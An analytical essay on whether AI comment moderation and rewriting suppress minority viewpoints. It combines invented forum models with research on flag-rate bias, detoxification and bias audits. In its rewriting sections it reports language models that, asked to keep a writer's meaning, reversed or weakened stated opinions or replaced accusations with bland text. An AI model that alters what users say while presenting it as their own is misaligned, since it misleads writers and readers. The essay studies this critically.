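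If every member of the tram forum behaved like that and the site asked random members to label comments, they would reject 28.6% of sceptical comments (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 16%) and 17.4% of supportive ones. A classifier trained on these labels would be biased from the start.

But the gap between the two rates would widen only slightly as sceptics left, from 11.2 percentage points to 11.9 after ten rounds of the model, when sceptics would be down to 7.6% of members. This is because the majority already did nearly all the labelling. The effect would be larger in a more evenly divided forum. If the majority grew from 60% to 70%, the gap would double, from 2.8 points to 5.6.

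Volunteer moderators are another possible source of labels. Huang and colleagues found that Reddit's moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that differed from their own politics. According to Dataconomy (2024), they studied more than 600 million comments and scored people from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat). The average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. Huang said in an interview for *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024) that the bias wasn't limited to one side. In the researchers' simulation, politically biased removals made echo chambers more intense. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the whole chain from biased moderation to echo chambers, but it concerns people who may have been reacting to the opinions themselves, not software that judges tone.

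Part of such a gap could also come from tone, if people write more angrily among opponents. *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (Jiang, 2020) found that comments on left-leaning and right-leaning YouTube videos were equally likely to be moderated once hate speech and extremeness were taken into account. YouTube uses both software and human moderators, so this result is somewhat closer to AI moderation. However, the study compared the politics of the videos, not the commenters, so it can't show how dissenters fared under either kind of video.

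Classifiers pick up the sensitivities of the people they learn from. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) describes classifiers trained on removals from individual subreddits, many of which flagged even neutral mentions of moderators. In 34% of the subreddits, the removal rate for comments containing the word "mod" was above 80%. Criticism of moderators often gets removed on Reddit, and the classifiers had apparently learned to flag the topic itself. On a forum with such a classifier, a sceptic who politely complained about unfair flagging might be flagged again.

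### Does the moderator become stricter?

This is the weakest step in the argument, because many AI moderators don't learn from the forum they moderate. Perspective gives a comment the same score on every site, and those scores don't change when a tram sceptic leaves one forum. A language model that follows a written prompt doesn't change either, unless the owner rewrites the prompt or the supplier replaces the model. The software can become part of a feedback loop only if the site retrains its classifier on its own members' reports or its own moderators' decisions.

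Uneven flagging can harm a small group more over time. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models users who leave in proportion to the errors that a system makes about them. Developers usually train a system to reduce its average error, which depends mostly on the largest group. When a small group shrinks, errors about its members count for less in the average, so the next version can serve them worse and drive more of them out. A system that is fair at first can become unfair this way. But the model describes machine learning in general, and the paper doesn't include a study of a comment section.

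People can also make a moderator stricter without retraining it. An owner who gets 40 complaints about gloomy tram comments might add "keep it positive" to the prompt. Or the site might have an escalation rule, as ChangeMyView does, where a third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban. Such a rule magnifies a difference in flag rates. If sceptics are flagged two and a half times as often as supporters, and each comment's chance of a flag is independent, 46% of sceptics would get the three flags needed for a ban within their first ten comments, compared with 7% of supporters.

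Human moderators may see this as good practice. Heitmayer (2026) reports interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 subreddits. They valued civility and rationality, much as theories of deliberation recommend, but put excluding "bad faith" participants above treating everyone equally. By bad faith they meant repeatedly refusing to correct violations. That is a sensible way to deal with trolls, but a sceptic who is repeatedly flagged by faulty software, and who keeps insisting that the comments broke no rule, could look just like a troll to moderators.

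### What speeds or stops the drift

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most in the ten-round model:

| Change to the model | Sceptics' share of members after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| The sceptics' flag rate rises by one percentage point each round | 6.9% |
| The software makes no mistakes (flag rates of 10% and 25%) | 7.5% |
| Newcomers replace everyone who leaves, and one in ten is a sceptic | 7.8% |
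| The software wrongly flags calm comments equally often on both sides | 8.0% |
| Only one flagged member in fifty leaves | 9.7% |
| Flagged sceptics are stubborn, and only 8% leave each round | 10.0% |
| Both sides have the same flag rate | 10.0% |

A moderator that makes no mistakes doesn't slow the drift, because sceptics in this forum write more insults. The loss of members is easier to defend when those who leave have broken a rule, but the remaining members still hear less from sceptics.

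Newcomers limit how far the forum drifts, but they don't stop the drift. If one in ten newcomers were a sceptic, the sceptics' share would eventually settle at about 4.3%. If sceptical newcomers stayed away because the forum already looked one-sided, there would be no such limit.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) concludes that to keep each group's share stable, a system has to equalise whatever makes people leave, which fits the last two rows. Equal flag rates keep the shares stable only if flagged people on both sides are equally likely to leave. If sceptics are more likely to leave after being flagged, for instance because they already suspect that the site is biased against them, equal rates won't be enough.

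Gradual drift can also end in a sudden collapse. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which people stay as long as a large enough share of the content is to their taste. When some leave, the forum becomes less attractive to others like them, who may follow. Suppose each tram sceptic stays only while at least 7.5% of published comments are sceptical. In the ten-round model, the share starts at 8.5% and drops to 7.4% after five rounds. The remaining 78 sceptics then all leave at once. Real people have different limits and would not all leave at the same moment, but an owner who saw only a slow decline could still be surprised by a collapse.

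### Forums also narrow without a moderator

*Scaling Expertise* (Weber, 2024) reviews studies of social networks and attributes the networks' one-sidedness mainly to people's own choice of like-minded company and agreeable content. In one study it discusses, Facebook's ranking showed conservatives about 5% less opposing content than their friends had shared, and liberals about 8% less. People then chose to engage with much less of the opposing content they saw. A forum that becomes more one-sided after adding an AI moderator might therefore have done so anyway.

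*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) followed members of a subreddit about Brexit through 27 political periods and found that those who stayed were the most resistant to changing their minds. A forum like that could keep its 10% of sceptics and still be a poor place for debate, because only the most stubborn members on each side would be left.

Abuse may also drive people out. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* links toxic comments directed at editors to a fall in their activity. This is a correlation, and the editors weren't necessarily dissenters.

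Suppose that, without a moderator, jeering drives out 6% of the outnumbered sceptics and 1% of supporters each round. After ten rounds, the sceptics' share would fall to 6.2%, compared with 6.9% under the uneven moderator. The 6.9% figure accounts for the departures the moderator itself causes and a fifth of those caused by jeering, because the moderator misses a fifth of heated comments. In this example even a biased moderator is better for the minority than none, but the result depends on how many sceptics the jeering drives out. If it drove out only 2% of them per round, they would do better without the moderator.

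The drift could also reverse. If a quieter forum attracted three new sceptics in the first round, they would roughly make up for the extra losses from uneven flagging, and with four the sceptics' share would start to rise. Dwork and colleagues show in their model that moderation can increase both the number of participants and the range of content, because removing a few people whom many others can't stand may keep the rest from leaving. They also mention that r/aww, a subreddit for cute pictures, bans "sad" content, which is the kind of tone rule that worries pessimists. People presumably go there to avoid such content, but the same rule in a forum about a town's finances would exclude much of what members need to discuss.

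### Six months of more civil feeds

The largest experiment on civility shows what happens when software gives civil posts more prominence without silencing anyone. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited American users of Facebook, Reddit and X, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. The main analysis covers 9,386 people, randomly assigned to a control group or one of five ranking methods. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election.

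Two of the methods used Jigsaw's Perspective, and Jigsaw paid for part of the work. The first moved posts and comments up if they scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second also moved them down for features such as insults and moral outrage. Neither added nor deleted anything, but in a batch of 50 posts, the average post moved about 15 places.

The researchers measured partisan hostility by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party's supporters and how comfortable they would be with friends from each side. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* reports that ranking civil posts higher reduced hostility by about 0.02 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Ranking civil posts higher and toxic ones lower reduced it by 0.042, which was statistically significant. The difference between the two methods was too small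 to show that the second worked better. Across all five methods, the gap in warmth between people's own side and the other side shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

These effects are small but useful, and they came from changing feeds only on desktop computers. They don't show whether people saw a wider or narrower range of views, because someone could feel warmer towards opponents either after reading their best arguments or after hearing less from them. None of the ten main outcomes measured the range of views, and Stray and colleagues left their data on the posts people saw, such as the number of political posts and their average toxicity, for a companion study.

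The experiment also couldn't test whether people leave when their posts are demoted. The extension changed only the participants' feeds, so the people who wrote the demoted posts kept nearly all their readers and had no reason to notice.

Another of the five methods is more relevant to pessimists because it excluded the most pessimistic posts, even though it was meant to show people that the other side was more varied than they thought. It replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as a conservative defending abortion rights. To choose these posts, the researchers had a language model score candidates for several qualities, and they excluded those that scored too highly for "pessimistic framing". They also excluded strongly partisan posts. The method had no significant effect on hostility, and people reported somewhat worse experiences on the sites. The pessimism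 filter may have had nothing to do with either result, because the method changed several things at once.

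## Can a site soften tone without losing the view, and check that it has?

A site can often remove the insult from a comment and keep the opinion, but rewriting software sometimes drops or reverses the opinion. Giving writers the final say over the wording prevents the worst of these errors. To catch the rest, a site has to compare how its software treats comments from each side, and it may need to label several thousand comments first.

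### Rewriting toxic tweets instead of deleting them

Habibi and colleagues measured how much content a site loses when it deletes toxic tweets, then tried rewriting the tweets instead. They gave those with toxicity scores above 0.5 to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and told it to make minimal changes and preserve the content. The average toxicity score fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Rewriting distorted the content less than deletion did, especially at lower toxicity thresholds. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the most toxic tweets often contain only insults, so rewriting them preserves little, while milder ones are more likely to make a point as well.

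The advantage of rewriting was small for topics where a large share of the tweets were toxic, so it helps least with the topics that lose the most tweets to deletion.

The rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. But a tweet and its rewrite can share a subject, a style and several hashtags without making the same claim. The paper's own examples show the difference:

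| Original tweet | Rewrite | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Swears at 60 million Americans for a "racist hateful" vote | Still calls the vote racist and hateful, but ends "I strongly disagree with you" | The opinion survives |
| Calls Mexico's leaders worthless and says they are ruining the country | Says they are "making poor choices" and ruining the country | The opinion survives in a weaker form |
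| Accuses the prophet Muhammad of murder and sexual crimes | Says he "has been described in various ways, including controversial ones" | The accusation disappears |
| Mocks the victims of Auschwitz and abuses Jews | Keeps the mockery and adds "I have strong feelings about this topic" | The hatred survives in politer words |

The third rewrite is in one respect worse than deletion, which would only have silenced the tweet's writer, because it publishes a bland remark that the writer never made. In the tram forum, the same treatment would turn "the council lied about the forecasts" into "people have described the forecasts in various ways". Wang (2026) warns in *AMEND*, a paper about a rewriting system, that careless rewriting can become covert censorship. The fourth rewrite fails in the opposite direction, and a site would have done better to delete the tweet. Habibi and colleagues accept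 that some posts aren't worth saving, and that users may find rewriting intrusive or manipulative.

### Changing a few words or the whole sentence

A site can protect the opinion by changing only the offensive words. *AraDetox* (2026), which describes a collection of Arabic rewrites, gives the example of "No, you are the dog, you pig". The polite version tells the other person that they are the one behaving unacceptably, so the criticism survives. But narrow edits can leave the attack in place. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes one earlier system that removed the toxicity but lost most of the meaning, and another that kept the meaning but left much of the toxicity.

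Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had 31 people compare narrow and broad rewrites of 60 offensive texts. For the narrow version, the prompt listed the harmful words and included an instruction to change only those. People preferred the broad rewrite for 39 texts and the narrow one for 15, with no clear winner for the other six. The broad rewrite's lead came from the milder texts, where people preferred it for 26 and the narrow one for only one. Preferences were split almost evenly on the strongly offensive texts.

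People who chose a narrow edit usually said the broad one changed too much or lost meaning, while those who chose a broad edit usually said it removed more of the harm. None of them had written the texts, and a tram sceptic would probably care more about meaning lost from their own post than a stranger would.

Park also scored the rewrites automatically, with a formula that many evaluations use in some form:

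score = λ × reduction in toxicity + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

On the 30 texts with these scores, the narrow edit won 86.7% of the comparisons when only similarity counted (λ = 0) and 23.3% when only toxicity counted (λ = 1). A company that sells a rewriting tool could therefore make either method look better by choosing λ. Park recommends reporting the two measures separately, which would also let a site see how much meaning it loses.

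### Edits that move the opinion

A rewrite can also keep the subject but change the writer's position on it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 13 contested topics, asking them to improve social media posts, or to turn arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then estimated the opinion in each text before and after the edit, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

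All the models pushed opinions in a consistent direction on at least some topics. Most posts stayed on the same side of the question and only moved along the scale. Others changed sides, mostly in one direction. These are the rates for an open model from Google and a proprietary one from OpenAI:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
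|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear energy | 27.3% | 0.5% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Nuclear energy is the closest of these topics to the tram. Gemma seems to have turned more than a quarter of the arguments against nuclear energy into posts in favour, and almost never did the reverse. Another model apparently took a sarcastic post about climate change literally. The writer had pretended to be alarmed that ice cracks in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The edited version expressed sincere alarm and included a hashtag for climate action.

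Some of these reversals are probably measurement errors. The classifiers misjudged 7% to 18% of the human-written texts, depending on the topic, and an upbeat edit could look more favourable to a classifier than to a person. The prompts also asked for better or more engaging posts rather than more polite ones. Still, the reversal rates are high for models that were told to preserve the meaning, and the reversals usually went in the same direction across models.

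A writer who reads the edit before posting it will probably notice a reversal. A small push is easier to miss, and Tsirtsis and colleagues show how small pushes could add up. In their mathematical model, people repeatedly update their opinions:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion of one's contacts, as edited

Here λ is a person's stubbornness. Suppose the software keeps a share m of each opinion and pulls the rest towards a fixed point. If everyone is equally stubborn and contacts influence each other equally, the final shift in the average opinion is the immediate shift multiplied by

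(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m)]

For example, if the average opinion of the tram is 0.5 and the software pulls every post a tenth of the way towards 0.8, the immediate shift is 0.03. With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9, so the average eventually rises by almost 0.06. In simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the immediate one.

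The drift appeared in simulated opinions on a real network, and nobody has measured it on a working site. Its direction depends on the software, so it could favour sceptics as easily as supporters. In the simulations, it was largest when the two sides were nearly equal in size and the software favoured the smaller one.

### Leaving the choice to the writer

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on AI-suggested rewording. In October 2022, 1,574 people joined online chats about American gun laws, each with a partner who disagreed. In some chats, GPT-3 regularly offered one partner three rewordings of a message. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that that person's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it or send the original.

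Writers accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversations about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did, and were more willing to respect opponents' views. Neither person's opinion of gun laws changed more than in the unassisted chats. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again almost three months later.

This is the most encouraging evidence for rewording, but Argyle and colleagues showed only that the reworded messages covered the same topics as the originals, not that they took the same positions. "Gun laws are too strict" and "gun laws are too weak", for example, have the same topic. Writers presumably rejected suggestions that said the opposite of what they meant, but they may have accepted ones that weakened their views. The suggestions also came at regular intervals, whatever the tone of the message,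 so unlike a moderator's suggestions, they didn't imply that the writer had done anything wrong.

A site can also give feedback and leave the rewriting to the writer. In a Korean experiment by Shin et al., 421 adults commented on a contentious thread and received either general feedback or an AI score of their comment's sentiment. About 21% revised their comment, and the score prompted more revisions than general feedback did. In a second study, observers perceived less conflict in discussions that contained comments revised after a score.

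But a sentiment score measures how positive a text is, not how polite it is. The calm tram comment would probably score low because it predicts thirty years of losses. It contains no insult to remove, so its writer could raise the score only by sounding more hopeful about the tram.

*Helping or Hindering?* (Park, Park and Jeong, 2026) compared blocking with polite rewriting while people wrote comments. Rewriting mainly affected the meaning and emotion of the comments, whereas blocking mainly affected how people judged the moderation. A site that waits for complaints could therefore miss how its rewriting tool affects the opinions people express.

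### What overrides, appeals, reviewers and filters cost

Letting writers override a flag means their comments are posted immediately in their own words, but it also lets insults through, and most people who received Twitter's prompts sent their drafts unchanged. Limiting each writer's overrides, as in the LessWrong proposal, would reduce the abuse. But in the invented forum of a thousand comments, the software wrongly flags 6% of calm sceptical comments and 2% of calm supportive ones. At those rates, sceptics would need three times as many overrides to post the same number of calm comments.

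Appeals take up the writer's time, and a comment restored on appeal appears late. Appeals can also make unfairness worse. Suppose half the wrongly flagged supporters appeal and win, but only one in ten wrongly flagged sceptics does, because the rest expect to lose. The share of calm comments that stay hidden falls from 2% to 1% for supporters and from 6% to 5.4% for sceptics. Before appeals, a calm sceptical comment was three times as likely to be hidden as a calm supportive one. After appeals, it is more than five times as likely.

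If a person reviews every flag, nobody has to appeal. In the same forum, the software flags about 113 of every 1,000 comments, so reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take nearly an hour. That is manageable for a town forum but not for a large platform. The reviewer may also share the majority's opinion of the tram. A second reviewer who can't see the first one's decisions would show how much decisions depend on the reviewer, but would double the reviewing time.

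Reader-set filters keep the original comment available, but they don't correct a biased score. If 90% of readers keep the default setting, a calm comment that it wrongly hides will reach only the other 10%.

A reader can also have software summarise a rude thread without changing it for anyone else. *Politeness Man* (Chua, 2026) describes a tool that discards the insults and states the best argument on each side. It reduced a thread of 500 comments about transgender basketball players to 500 words, which Chua found useful despite disagreeing with some of the arguments. The tool took an hour to build and had little testing. Such a summary also has to leave things out, and could easily omit an argument that appears in only one comment.

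### Testing the moderator with matched comments

A site can check for viewpoint bias by writing comments in sets of four. Within each set, two versions differ only in viewpoint and two differ only in tone. The average scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Calm | Heated |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Sceptic | 0.21 | 0.86 |

Changing the tone from calm to heated adds about 0.65 to the score on both sides, so the software responds to tone. But a sceptic's comment also scores 0.08 or 0.09 higher than a supporter's in the same tone. With a threshold of 0.8, that difference is enough that the site would flag the sceptic's insult and publish the supporter's.

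Keeping the tone fixed is the hard part. People from both sides should rate the tone of each version, and the site should drop any set they disagree on. The site also needs gloomy and cheerful versions, so that it doesn't mistake a penalty on pessimism for a penalty on scepticism.

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used such small edits to show that Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's language models, called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic but passed the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Among news comments that human raters had called non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used the word four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. All seven language models in the study had the same fault to some extent.

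This bias against the word "you" could easily become a bias against people with a minority view, because a sceptic who answers nine opponents will probably write "you" more often than supporters who mostly agree with each other.

A good overall accuracy figure wouldn't have revealed the problem. Yue and Vance compared Haiku with Gemma, setting each to flag as many comments as the raters did. Haiku agreed with the raters more often (a kappa of 0.31, against 0.26 for Gemma). But it wrongly showed toxicity rising in deeper replies, while Gemma, like the raters, showed a slight fall. A supplier's claim that its software agrees with human moderators is therefore weak evidence that the software's mistakes fall evenly.

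If the matched comments reveal a bias, the prompt may be the cause. Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited a button on X that has Grok, the company's AI model, explain a post. Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. The researchers removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time, and the bias stopped being statistically significant only when they removed the one about "challenging mainstream narratives". A forum owner could likewise remove "keep it constructive" from the moderator's prompt and run the matched comments again to see whether the bias remains.

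### How many real comments a site needs

Matched comments are artificial, so a site should also compare false-positive rates on real ones. It would take calm comments from everything members submitted, including what the software blocked, and have people label each one by viewpoint without knowing whether the software flagged it. Then it would compare the share of these comments that the software had flagged on each side.

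Small samples can't settle the matter. To compare a rate p₁ on one side with a rate p₂ on the other, the number of comments needed from each side is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a fair moderator would look biased in only one test in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. For false-positive rates of 5% and 8%, this gives

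n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

A larger difference takes far fewer comments to detect. With the invented forum's rates of 2% and 6%, 373 comments from each side are enough. Detecting a difference between 5% and 6% would take more than 8,100 from each side.

In that forum, only 75 of every 1,000 comments are calm and sceptical, so the site would have to wait for about 14,000 comments to collect 1,055 such comments. It can shorten the wait by labelling more of the supporters' comments. With nine supportive comments for every sceptical one, it needs only about 690 sceptical ones, but it has to label nearly 6,900 comments in total instead of 2,110. The formula also assumes that the comments are independent, so the site needs more if one person wrote 200 of the sceptical ones.

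A site that rewrites comments needs a similar test of the rewrites. It could show people only the rewritten comments, ask which side each writer takes and how strongly, and compare their answers with what the writers say they meant. It should count the changes in each direction separately, because many changes could cancel out and leave an average near zero.

### Asking people who didn't post

None of these tests covers comments that people never wrote. To learn about some of those, the site could survey a random sample of members who read the tram threads without commenting. It would ask what they think of the tram, then why they didn't comment, with "I had nothing to add" as one of the possible answers.

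The site could also ask these members what they would have posted and run those comments privately through the moderator. This would partly fill the gap in the moderation log. If the software passes nearly all the comments, the members' fears are mostly unfounded, and the site can publish the result to reassure them. If it flags many of the sceptics' calm comments, the site has to fix the software first.

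By the same formula, if 40% of the silent sceptics and 20% of the silent supporters blamed the moderator, 79 replies from each side would be enough to detect the difference. But a forum with only 100 sceptics is unlikely to get that many replies from the silent ones, and those who distrust the site most may also ignore its survey.

### Maximum equal approval

The site still has to decide what counts as neutral. It can compare false-positive rates for flags, but there is no single correct rewrite or summary to compare against. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard for AI answers to controversial questions that a forum could borrow, called "maximum equal approval". The method is to survey people on each side of an issue about whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, then choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides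 reach equally.

Suppose the tram forum is choosing between two prompts for summarising threads. With prompt A, 92% of supporters and 41% of sceptics say the summaries represent them fairly. With prompt B, 74% of each side do. If all 1,000 members counted equally, A would win by 87% to 74%. Maximum equal approval selects B, because the sceptics' percentage matters as much as the supporters', however few sceptics there are.

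That protects a minority of 100 fairly well, but a minority of five badly. Suppose five members oppose the tram because they think the town should have no public transport at all. If the site counts them as sceptics, they can change the sceptics' approval by at most five percentage points, so a summary could leave out their argument and still score well. If the site treats them as a separate side, each of them can change that side's approval by 20 points. If four of the five then reject every summary, strict equality would favour a summary that only 20% of all members approve of.

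Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides, and a survey can't settle that. A member who is the first to hold an opinion has no side. A fixed rule would protect that person better, such as never rewriting or hiding a comment that stays on topic and insults nobody.
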